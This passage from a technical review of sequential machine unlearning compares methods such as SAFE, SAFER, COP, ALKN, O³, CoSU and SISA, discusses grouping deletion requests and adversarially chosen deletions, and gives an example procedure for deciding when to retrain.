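According to a separate theorem, the added noise makes every round satisfy the ε and δ definition of approximate unlearning. The theorem requires noise with variance W√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε on each weight, where W is an upper limit on the length of the whole weight vector. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and W = 100, the noise has a standard deviation of about 22. Most weights in a trained network are much smaller than 1, so noise on that scale would destroy the network. For the experiments, the supplement gives only the learning rate and the weight of the forgetting term, not ε or δ. The accuracy figures presumably come from models with far less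 noise, to which the guarantee does not apply.

SAFE is also poorly suited to a legal duty to erase data. It keeps θ₀, which Grimes and colleagues argue an operator must destroy, and it reuses every earlier forget set each time it computes the forgetting term.

### Holding the retained classes in place

SAFER, from Park and colleagues, continues from the latest model and is designed to stop the retained classes from drifting into one another. It works on each image's features, the numbers that the network passes to its final layer. A small encoder compresses a retained image's features and label into a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the features from that code. The classifier then receives the average of the original and reconstructed features.

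The loss on retained images adds several terms to the usual classification error. One penalises the difference between features and reconstruction, which draws images of the same class together. Another keeps the codes within a smooth, limited range, and a third pushes them away from the running average of all codes so that the classes do not merge. Compact, well-separated classes should tolerate some drift before images cross a boundary.

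For deleted images, SAFER aims for a negative margin:

margin = score of the true label − highest score of any other label

SAFER trains the network on the forget set towards random target probabilities for the retained classes and a target of zero for every deleted class. The slope of this loss with respect to a deleted class's score is p, the probability the network gives that class. The update therefore lowers that score strongly at p = 0.9 and barely at p = 0.01. Unlike in gradient ascent, the effect shrinks on its own as p falls.

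Classes deleted in earlier rounds also have a target of zero, so each new round pushes their scores down without needing their images. This may be why accuracy on forgotten classes stayed at zero in every later round on CIFAR-100 and VGGFace2.

The argument fails on MUFAC, where the operator deletes people and the labels are age groups. A deleted person's age group is still in the retain set, so the target for that label is not zero, and no label belongs only to people deleted earlier. Accuracy on the first 20 people was 71.94% in the round that deleted them and 75.95% in the next. In the third round, accuracy on all 40 people deleted earlier was 78.65%, compared with 66.80% for the retrained reference. The corrected formula for forgetting reversal gives a rise of 6.1 points a round.

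The size of the problem is uncertain because the reference model's accuracy is unstable here. It scored 73.69% on the same 20 people in the first round and 61.66% in the second, although it trained on none of their photographs in either round. The figures average only three runs.

It is also unclear how much the compactness terms contribute. Park and colleagues tested versions of SAFER without the margin, and by the third round on CIFAR-100 these versions had Tug of War scores between 0.39 and 0.46, against 0.998 for the full method, so the margin is essential. But they tested no version that kept the margin and removed the compactness terms, so their experiment cannot show whether those terms prevent knowledge erosion. Ordinary training on the retain set might prevent it equally well, since SCRUB's retain accuracy was about as stable as SAFER's.

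SAFER needs the retain set in every round, and its running time is similar to that of other methods that train on retained data.

### Keeping updates away from earlier deletions

COP, from Belieni and colleagues, stops new updates from changing how the network responds to data it has already forgotten. The researchers reason that once a round has removed its forget set, further movement in the same directions is harmful because it either erases more than necessary, which reduces utility, or brings the forgotten content back.

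Each linear layer multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W. An update ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔWx, so an update with ΔWx = 0 has no effect on that example. After every round, COP runs the forget set through the network and records the inputs to each layer. It stores the main directions of those inputs as the columns of a matrix V. In later rounds, it removes the part of each gradient G that lies along the stored directions:

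G̃ = G − (GV)Vᵀ

For example, a layer might have two inputs and one output. An example deleted in the first round produces the inputs (0.6, 0.8), which form the stored direction. The new forget set produces the inputs (1, 0) and the gradient (1, 0). The overlap between the gradient and the stored direction is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so COP subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the gradient, which leaves (0.64, −0.48).

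With a step size of 0.1, the original gradient would have shifted the output for the old example by 0.06. The projected gradient shifts it by 0.1 × (0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8) = 0. However, the projection also weakens the deletion, since the output for the new example moves by 0.064 instead of 0.1. If the new example had also produced the inputs (0.6, 0.8), the projection would have reduced the gradient to zero.

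COP therefore limits an update most when a request resembles earlier ones. This helps if the earlier requests have already weakened the model's knowledge of the new material, as Wuerkaixi and colleagues found with similar authors. Otherwise, the new material may be hard to remove.

Belieni and colleagues prove that later steps of any size leave a protected example's output unchanged, as long as the stored directions cover all its inputs at every layer, every trainable weight belongs to a projected linear layer, and the projection applies to the final step. Their experiments don't meet these conditions, because they store only the main directions and use the optimizer AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately after the projection. At the start of training, this would turn a projected step of (0.64, −0.48) into roughly (1, −1), and the output for the old example would move by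 0.02. The protection is approximate, as they acknowledge, and the errors can add up over many rounds.

COP can also run out of free directions. In the main experiments, it stored up to 256 new directions per layer in each round. At that rate, a layer with 2,048 inputs could have none left after eight rounds, and no later request could change that layer. Storing fewer directions postpones this but preserved less utility in a test on TOFU. Storage also grows, and after five rounds the stored directions for such a layer could contain 2.6 million numbers, compared with 4.2 million weights in the layer itself if it has as many outputs as inputs. The stored directions are derived from the deleted data, so a strict duty to erase might extend to them.

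With Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model than the one in the earlier comparison, utility fell from 0.584 after the first TOFU request to 0.496 after the fifth under NPO, and from 0.575 to 0.532 under COP. Forgetting was no worse with COP. It is less certain why COP lost less utility, because removing part of every gradient also makes the updates smaller, and smaller updates do less damage in any direction. The paper has no control that projects away the same number of random directions, which would have shown whether the choice of directions matters.

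COP protects earlier deletions and preserves utility only indirectly, but other methods protect retained knowledge more directly. Belieni and colleagues describe two that handle a single request. One, for image classifiers, projects the forget gradient away from the inputs that retained images produce. The other, for language models, projects it away from the gradients of the retain loss. Belieni and colleagues also describe a 2026 method for sequences of requests to image-generating diffusion models. It keeps changes out of the directions used by concepts related to the target, such as other dog breeds when the target is one breed.

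### Changing different weights for each request

ALKN, from Wuerkaixi and colleagues, starts by training a copy of the latest model to know the forget set better. It then moves the latest model in the opposite direction:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − 0.8 × (θ_trained − θₜ₋₁)

If the training raises a weight from 2.0 to 2.5, the weight in the unlearned model is 2.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. Ordinary training lowers a loss that cannot go below zero, so it settles, unlike gradient ascent. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove this for logistic regression.

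Soft labels adapt the strength of the update to what the model still knows. Before each round, ALKN records the probability p that the model gives each correct token, and multiplies that token's loss by

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(10(1 − p)))

The weight is 0.475 at p = 0.99 and 0.0067 at p = 0.5, which changes the initial slopes from −0.01 and −0.5 to −0.0048 and −0.0033. Half-forgotten material therefore gets a slightly weaker gradient than material the model still predicts with high probability. However, the experiments used Adam, which largely cancels changes in overall gradient size, so the soft labels may work mainly by shifting emphasis towards those high-probability tokens.

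ALKN also directs successive requests towards different weights. It keeps a running score for every weight and lowers the score of weights that earlier rounds changed a lot. All weights can change at the start of a round, but only the 30% with the highest scores can still change at the end. Weights that were in the top 30% in an earlier round have a lower learning rate. Three groups with no overlap would cover 90% of the weights, so the groups must overlap from the fourth round on.

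The score is also supposed to favour weights that can change without harming retained knowledge, but the printed rule appears to have the wrong sign. It raises a weight's score when the losses on the forget set and the retain set slope the same way. If the slopes are 0.5 and 0.2, training on the forget set lowers the weight, and reversing that change raises the weight and increases the retain loss. The rule would select the weights whose change does the most harm. The derivation in the paper's appendix drops a minus sign at this point.

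The code may use the correct sign, because the component helped in practice. After five TOFU requests, utility was 0.453 with the full method, 0.389 without the scores, and 0.377 without the lower learning rates. Both reduced versions also forgot more than the full method did, so stronger unlearning may explain part of the difference in utility.

ALKN needs a retain set, and during each round it must store a gradient and a score for every weight, in addition to the model and its copy. Wuerkaixi and colleagues suggest saving memory by keeping only the signs of the largest retain gradients. Belieni and colleagues describe another adaptive method, FIT, which filters out redundant requests and chooses an unlearning algorithm and a set of layers for each remaining request.

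### Adding a removable part to a frozen model

O³, from Gao and colleagues, never changes the original weights. It adds a low-rank adapter, a pair of small tables A and B whose product has the same shape as a layer's weights W, so that the layer computes

output = Wx + s(x) × ABx

Training adjusts only A and B, about 20 million numbers for a model with 6.8 billion weights, so that the adapter gives refusals or random answers to the questions in the forget set. The strength s(x) depends on how closely the user's question resembles deleted material, and is meant to switch the adapter off for unrelated questions. The method needs no retain data.

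All requests share one adapter. To keep them from interfering, Gao and colleagues penalize overlap between the new A and the A from the previous round. With a single adapter, satisfying this penalty can erase the earlier correction. Suppose A has one column, which was (1, 0) after the first request. The penalty is zero only if the new column has no overlap with it, as with (0, 1). The adapter can then no longer affect the first output, so the first correction is lost. The penalty has a weight of only 0.1, so in practice the result is a compromise. Losing the old correction may also matter little, because an adapter that has learned to refuse almost any question will refuse the old ones too.

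O³ therefore depends heavily on its detectors. It trains one for each request, using a separate language model, to measure how far a new question lies from that request's forget set. It then applies the adapter at the highest strength that any detector gives. The printed formula for this strength is probably incomplete, because it never gives a value below 0.5, which means the adapter would affect every question.

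Damage can accumulate even though the weights are frozen. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unrelated questions, independently of the others, five detectors together flag about 5% and a hundred flag about 63%. Consistent with this, Belieni and colleagues found that O³'s utility on RWKU fell from 0.273 after the first request to 0.062 after the fifth. Changes in the shared adapter could also have caused the decline, and utility after the first request was already well below the original model's 0.497.

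Each question must also pass through every detector, so answering takes more computation as the number of unlearning requests grows. Gao and colleagues reported 5.6% extra computation in their experiments.

Refusal rules don't require training even an adapter. In CURaTE, a 2026 system that Belieni and colleagues describe, a separate model compares each question with a stored list of deletion requests, and the system refuses to answer if the question is similar enough to a request. The language model is unchanged, so its answers to other questions are as good as before, except when the system refuses one by mistake. As with O³, the information people asked to delete stays in the weights, and the stored list is also a record of what they wanted removed.

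### What the operator needs and has to keep

The table compares the five methods that researchers tested on sequences of requests. COP is used on top of another unlearning method, so its row is for COP combined with a method that trains on retained data.

| Method | Data needed in a new round | Kept between rounds | Longest sequence | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | New and all earlier forget sets | Original weights, stored gradient, class statistics, deleted data | 40 rounds | Forget accuracy near the reference, but membership attack succeeds more often |
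| SAFER | New forget set, retain set | Latest model | 5 rounds | Accuracy and membership scores near the reference for whole classes; some reversal for individuals |
| COP | New forget set, retain set | Latest model, stored directions | 5 rounds | Weaker recall of the deleted answers; no relearning or extraction attacks |
| ALKN | New forget set, retain set | Latest model, record of weights already changed | 7 rounds | Weaker recall and lower membership scores |
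| O³ | New forget set | Original weights, adapter, one detector per request | 5 rounds | Changed answers only; the original weights still hold the data |

An operator who must destroy the original model can use only SAFER, COP or ALKN. All three need retained data, which can strengthen the model's memory of examples that later requests will target. Siddiqui and colleagues found that it can also revive examples the model had apparently forgotten. COP also applies its projection to the retain gradient, which should make such a revival less likely, but its tests of forgetting use only questions from the forget sets. They do not include reworded questions or the kind of further training that restored deleted names in experiments by Yoon and colleagues.

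## When to group requests and when to retrain

An operator can run fewer unlearning rounds by waiting for several requests and handling them together. Grouping seemed to help in Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, but the targets for forgetting differed, so it was hard to isolate the effect of the number of rounds.

### Forty rounds or twenty

Shen and colleagues removed 16,000 random training examples in either 40 rounds of 400 or 20 rounds of 800. They tested SAFE, Unroll and the descent baseline. They also tested CaMU, which trains on altered versions of the deleted examples, and Lcode, which applies gradient ascent to selected weights. Each cell gives average test accuracy with 40 rounds, then with 20.

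| Method | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 98.97 / 98.97 | 90.24 / 90.21 | 90.45 / 90.35 | 41.60 / 40.91 |
| SAFE | 98.86 / 98.73 | 88.82 / 89.38 | 85.80 / 85.84 | 43.46 / 35.43 |
| Unroll | 98.27 / 99.01 | 87.89 / 88.08 | 83.37 / 81.87 | 40.64 / 41.39 |
| CaMU | 98.47 / 98.44 | 88.67 / 88.66 | 89.84 / 89.56 | 31.20 / 31.14 |
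| Descent baseline | 98.79 / 98.92 | 89.60 / 89.93 | 85.43 / 69.00 | 19.96 / 20.13 |
| Lcode | 28.92 / 29.77 | 24.57 / 24.78 | 22.90 / 22.12 | 11.27 / 11.93 |

The averages cover all rounds, but the total deleted so far was similar on average, at 8,200 examples in the longer sequence and 8,400 in the shorter one. Accuracy differed by less than one point in 21 of the 24 comparisons. In the other three, accuracy was higher with 40 small rounds.

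This result is weak evidence that grouping has no benefit, because the experiment hardly tests accumulated damage. SAFE cannot accumulate damage because it always returns to the original weights. Unroll and CaMU probably processed all the deletions so far at once, as Shen and colleagues had them do in a related experiment. Lcode had already collapsed in both conditions. Only the descent baseline is left, and its results were nearly the same between the two conditions on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy with 20 rounds had a standard deviation of 26.7 points, so a minority of collapsed runs may explain the low average.

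SAFE's loss of eight points on Tiny ImageNet probably comes from its step size. The step is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the planned number of rounds, so it is 41% longer with 20 rounds than with 40. Another of the paper's experiments supports this explanation, since accuracy was 33.26% after deleting only 4,000 images in ten rounds with a step twice as long as in the 40-round sequence. The longer step in the 20-round sequence also brought accuracy on the deleted images closer to the retrained reference.

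One MNIST result may be a copying error, because Unroll's retain, forget and test accuracies over 40 rounds are identical to the descent baseline's over 20 rounds in the main experiment.

### What waiting saves and what it costs

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis recommends letting requests accumulate when the operator has no retained data. Without such data, AMUN lost accuracy over five requests, and fewer rounds should reduce the loss. If the operator has a sample of the retain set, the thesis recommends training on it instead. The thesis does not compare grouped and separate requests directly, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

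Waiting could also help when the operator has retained data, because each round of training on that data reinforces examples that people will later ask to have unlearned. For the same reason, the operator should remove a person's records from the retain set as soon as the request arrives, even if the unlearning happens weeks later.

Delaying erasure leaves the person who requested it at risk, because their data still influences the live model and attackers can still query it. Any legal deadline for erasure limits how long the operator can wait.

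Grouping all requests into one final release can also leave people unable to request deletion when they need it. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a company that collects requests, unlearns them together and then publishes the model's weights. Bob tests the model beforehand, finds that it does not reproduce his personal information and makes no request. After the company removes other people's data, the published model does reproduce it, and Bob can no longer do anything about it. If the company handled requests continuously, or in regular groups such as one a week, he could still ask for deletion.

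### Adding up an error budget

Some methods come with a mathematical limit on how far the unlearned model can be from a retrained one. This is usually the (ε, δ) definition of approximate unlearning given earlier, often with the probability of each outcome bounded from below as well as above. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, if retraining produces a model in a given set 10% of the time, unlearning must do so between 6.1% and 16.5% of the time. An observer who sees only the final model therefore gets little evidence about which procedure produced it.

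Certified removal, which Chuan Guo and colleagues published in 2020, provides such a guarantee for linear and logistic regression. After a deletion, it takes a Newton step:

θ′ = θ − H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the retain loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient is zero at the minimum, where retraining would end. If the loss is exactly quadratic, one step reaches the minimum. Otherwise a small gradient, called the residual, remains. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of movement, the residual is at most L/2 times the square of the step's length.

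The method Benarroch and colleagues describe adds a random term to the loss during the original training, which masks small residuals. It then keeps a running total of the residuals and retrains when the total reaches the limit of what the random term can mask.

As an invented example, suppose L is 2 and the noise can mask a total of 0.50. Deleting a typical example takes a step of 0.1 and adds at most 0.01 to the total, while deleting an unusual one takes a step of 0.3 and adds 0.09, nine times as much. After 30 typical deletions and two unusual ones, the total is 0.48. Another unusual deletion would raise it to 0.57, so the operator retrains and the total returns to zero.

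Grouping does not save any of this budget. If ten typical deletions each move the weights by 0.1 in the same direction, one combined step has length 1.0 and adds as much as 1.0 to the total, while ten separate steps add only 0.10. If the ten movements are at right angles to one another, the two totals are equal.

### Correcting old errors as new requests arrive

Descent-to-Delete, which Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi published in 2021, stops old errors from accumulating. After each deletion, it takes several gradient descent steps on the retain loss and then adds random noise to the weights. The analysis assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive m in every direction, and that its curvature never exceeds L. With a step size of 1/L, each descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum by at most 1 − m/L.

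Suppose m/L is 0.1, each round takes ten steps, and each deletion moves the minimum by at most one unit. Without noise, ten steps shrink any error to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of its size. The maximum error is 0.35 after the first round, 0.47 after the second and 0.51 after the third, and never exceeds 0.54. By contrast, errors in the linear model analysed earlier grew by 6% a round when the retain term was weak.

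The noise added to the weights makes long sequences of deletion requests harder to handle. An operator could keep a private copy of the weights without noise and start each round from it, but later updates might leak information about deleted records. Without this copy, the number of steps per request has to grow with the number of requests, according to Benarroch and colleagues.

Deep networks violate the convexity assumption. Their loss is nearly flat in many directions, where a descent step barely reduces the error, and curves downward in some others, where a step can increase the error. Newton steps can also become very large where the loss is nearly flat, because they divide the gradient by the curvature. A gradient of 0.01 produces a step of 0.005 where the curvature is 2, and a step of 100 where it is 0.0001.

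Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, compared methods for removing one class from a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Two common versions of the Newton method took steps with average lengths of about 3,700 and 840. Both reduced test accuracy to below 10%, compared with 81.3% after retraining. Their own method, CuReNUS, penalizes long steps. Its average step length was 0.38, and it kept test accuracy at 81.0%.

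CuReNUS also worked on ResNet-18, a deep network, when Bui and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class over five rounds, a fifth of the class each round. Retain accuracy ended at 90.3%, compared with 91.2% after retraining, and the model still correctly classified 2.3% of the last images deleted. But the method has no (ε, δ) guarantee. Its proofs show that it approaches a point where the retain loss is nearly flat, under assumptions about how smoothly the loss varies. That does not prove forgetting, because a model that has forgotten nothing can also have a low retain loss.

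### Retraining only part of the system

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, trains a separate network on each shard, or part, of the data. Within a shard, training adds the data in slices and saves the network before each new slice, so a deletion requires retraining only from the last save before the deleted example was added. Because SISA retrains, it needs no assumption about the shape of the loss.

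Grouping deletion requests saves a lot of computation when the training data is split into shards. Suppose there are 20 shards and, ignoring the slices, retraining one takes a twentieth of the computation of a full training run. Handling 100 random deletions one at a time requires 100 shard retrainings, equivalent to five full runs. Grouping them means retraining nearly all 20 shards once, which takes about as much computation as one full run.

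Approximation errors cannot accumulate under SISA, but its accuracy may be lower from the start. With 20 shards, each CIFAR-10 network is trained on only 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. Bui and colleagues point out that storing many large networks takes a lot of space and that sharding can reduce the accuracy of large models.

### A guarantee for long sequences

Benarroch and colleagues designed CoSU to correct the model after each deletion with a fixed number of noisy descent steps on the retain loss, however long the sequence of requests becomes. CoSU uses their alternative reference, in which the earlier rounds happen as usual but the current forget set was never in the training data. The amount of noise depends mainly on the size of the current request and the required level of privacy. Noise left over from earlier rounds also counts towards this amount.

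The extra loss on retained data provably stays below a fixed limit for any number of requests if the size of each request is capped and the privacy requirement does not keep getting stricter. The proof assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss. For the privacy guarantee, the requests must also be independent of one another and the released models. The operator must withdraw each old model and keep nothing else derived from deleted data.

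The experiments used handwritten digits and deleted all of one writer's digits at a time, for 100 writers, with ε = 0.5. Accuracy was 88.4% before any deletion.

| Steps per request | Average accuracy over 100 requests (%) | Accuracy at the worst request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| 15 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| 31 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| 51 | 87.4 | 86.6 |

Full retraining took 200 steps and gave 88.3% accuracy after the last request, so using a quarter of the computation lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate test with 50 single-image deletions, CoSU needed five steps per request and Descent-to-Delete needed about 340 to reach the same accuracy. However, Descent-to-Delete has a stricter guarantee, which compares the model with one retrained without any of the deleted data. Combining CoSU's certificates for separate requests does not give that guarantee.

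In the experiments, CoSU worked only on a logistic regression classifier. A ResNet-18 with frozen weights turned the images into features for that classifier, so the experiments did not train or alter a deep network. An operator could copy this arrangement if the people requesting deletion contributed only to the classifier's training data.

The independence assumption is a reason to group some requests even when waiting has no other benefit. To test it, Benarroch and colleagues attacked a model after deleting one artificial user, whose data consisted of 16 copies of a mislabelled image. On their leakage scale, zero means that the attacker learns nothing, and the certified limit was 0.30. Leakage was 0.15 when they deleted the user in one request, but 0.91 when they split the same records into eight requests and certified each one separately. Leakage for an ordinary writer never exceeded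 0.14. One person's records should therefore be deleted in a single request, and so should the records of people who leave together.

### Requests chosen to do damage

People can also choose their requests after seeing how the model responds, which Cianfarani and Cohen call adaptive requests. They cite earlier work showing that SISA's guarantee fails for such requests. For example, someone might infer from the predictions which shard holds certain records and choose later deletions accordingly. The remaining data in each shard would then depend on the original random split, whereas retraining from scratch would make a new split. The same work extended guarantees to adaptive requests by using differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what outputs reveal.

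Adaptive or coordinated requests can also reduce accuracy. Cianfarani and Cohen trained ResNet-18 on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of them in nine rounds, retraining from scratch each time. Random deletions left test accuracy at 83.2%. They also estimated each image's Shapley value, its average contribution to accuracy across subsets of the data. Deleting the images with the highest values first left accuracy at 81.6%, or 62.7% when they recalculated the values after each round.

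The last result does not depend on information leaked by the updated models. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that if unlearning means exact retraining, the best possible attacker who knows the whole dataset gains nothing from watching the models change. Recalculating the ranking probably helps because an image that is nearly redundant at first may become valuable once similar images are gone.

Knowing the whole dataset helps an attacker. In one theoretical example, the data has two equally common groups, and accuracy falls only if someone deletes a whole group. The attacker can delete about half of the examples. An attacker who knows the group sizes succeeds three-quarters of the time, while one who has to guess which group is smaller succeeds half the time. Members of an organisation who pool information and coordinate their requests could have this kind of advantage.

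The unlearning in the retraining experiment was exact, so all the lost accuracy came from losing data. With SCRUB, deleting images by the ranking calculated once at the start caused no visible loss, although retraining after the same deletions did. Longer training may explain part of the difference, but SCRUB's model may also have kept some benefit from the deleted images.

### A procedure for the operator

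No study has tested a complete rule for when to retrain, but the evidence suggests a workable one. Before deploying the model, the operator first runs a trial series of deletions covering ordinary examples, memorised ones and images close to the centres of their classes, and retrains a reference model after every round. The trial shows how quickly the unlearned model falls behind the retrained one and how much the retrained model changes between rounds.

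The operator also needs data to test for forgetting later, because it can't use people's records in tests after erasing them. One solution is to include some of the operator's own unusual images in the original training data and remove a few of them with each group of requests. The operator can keep these images and check whether the model starts to recognise them again.

Suppose a classifier starts with 92.0% test accuracy, and the operator will accept a model up to 1.5 points below the retrained reference. In the rehearsal, estimates of the reference were wrong by up to 0.4 points, so the operator retrains when the estimated gap reaches 1.1 points. Models that never saw the images used to test deletion classify 60% of them correctly, and the operator allows at most 70% after deletion.

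The operator groups requests by week and puts all the records of one person or organisation in the same group. The operator first applies each update to a copy of the model. If accuracy falls by more than 0.4 points in one round, an alarm stops the release. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Week | Estimated reference accuracy (%) | Model accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Accuracy on deleted test images (%) | Decision |
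|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 0.2 | 61 | Release |
| 2 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 0.3 | 62 | Release |
| 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 0.4 | 64 | Release |
| 4, first attempt | 91.8 | 90.6 | 1.2 | 58 | Reject |
| 4, gentler settings | 91.8 | 91.2 | 0.6 | 65 | Release |
| 5 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 0.7 | 68 | Release |
| 6 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 0.7 | 73 | Retrain |

In week 4, the first attempt lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, so the operator discards the copy and tries again with more retained data and smaller steps. If no settings worked, the operator would have to retrain, since the people in that group are still entitled to have their data deleted. In week 6, accuracy is well within its limit, but the model has begun to recognise deleted images again, which a rule based on accuracy alone would have missed.

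The model retrained in week 6 replaces the old one and shows how far the old one had fallen behind. If it scores 92.2%, the true gap was 1.2 points instead of the estimated 0.7. This error of 0.5 points exceeds the allowance of 0.4, so the operator should retrain sooner next time. The operator must add new test images to the training data before this run, because the retrained model will never have seen the deleted ones.

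If retraining takes 100 hours of computing and each attempt at unlearning takes 8, including checks, the work in these six weeks takes 156 hours. Retraining every week would take 600. But unlearning can also take longer than retraining. When Bui and colleagues deleted news articles from a fine-tuned Llama-2 model, SCRUB took about 6,800 seconds per request and repeating the fine-tuning took about 4,800.

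Few operators can retrain a large language model from scratch. But if the data subject to deletion was used only in fine-tuning, they can return to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning without the deleted examples. Bui and colleagues did this for the TOFU questions in 15 minutes.
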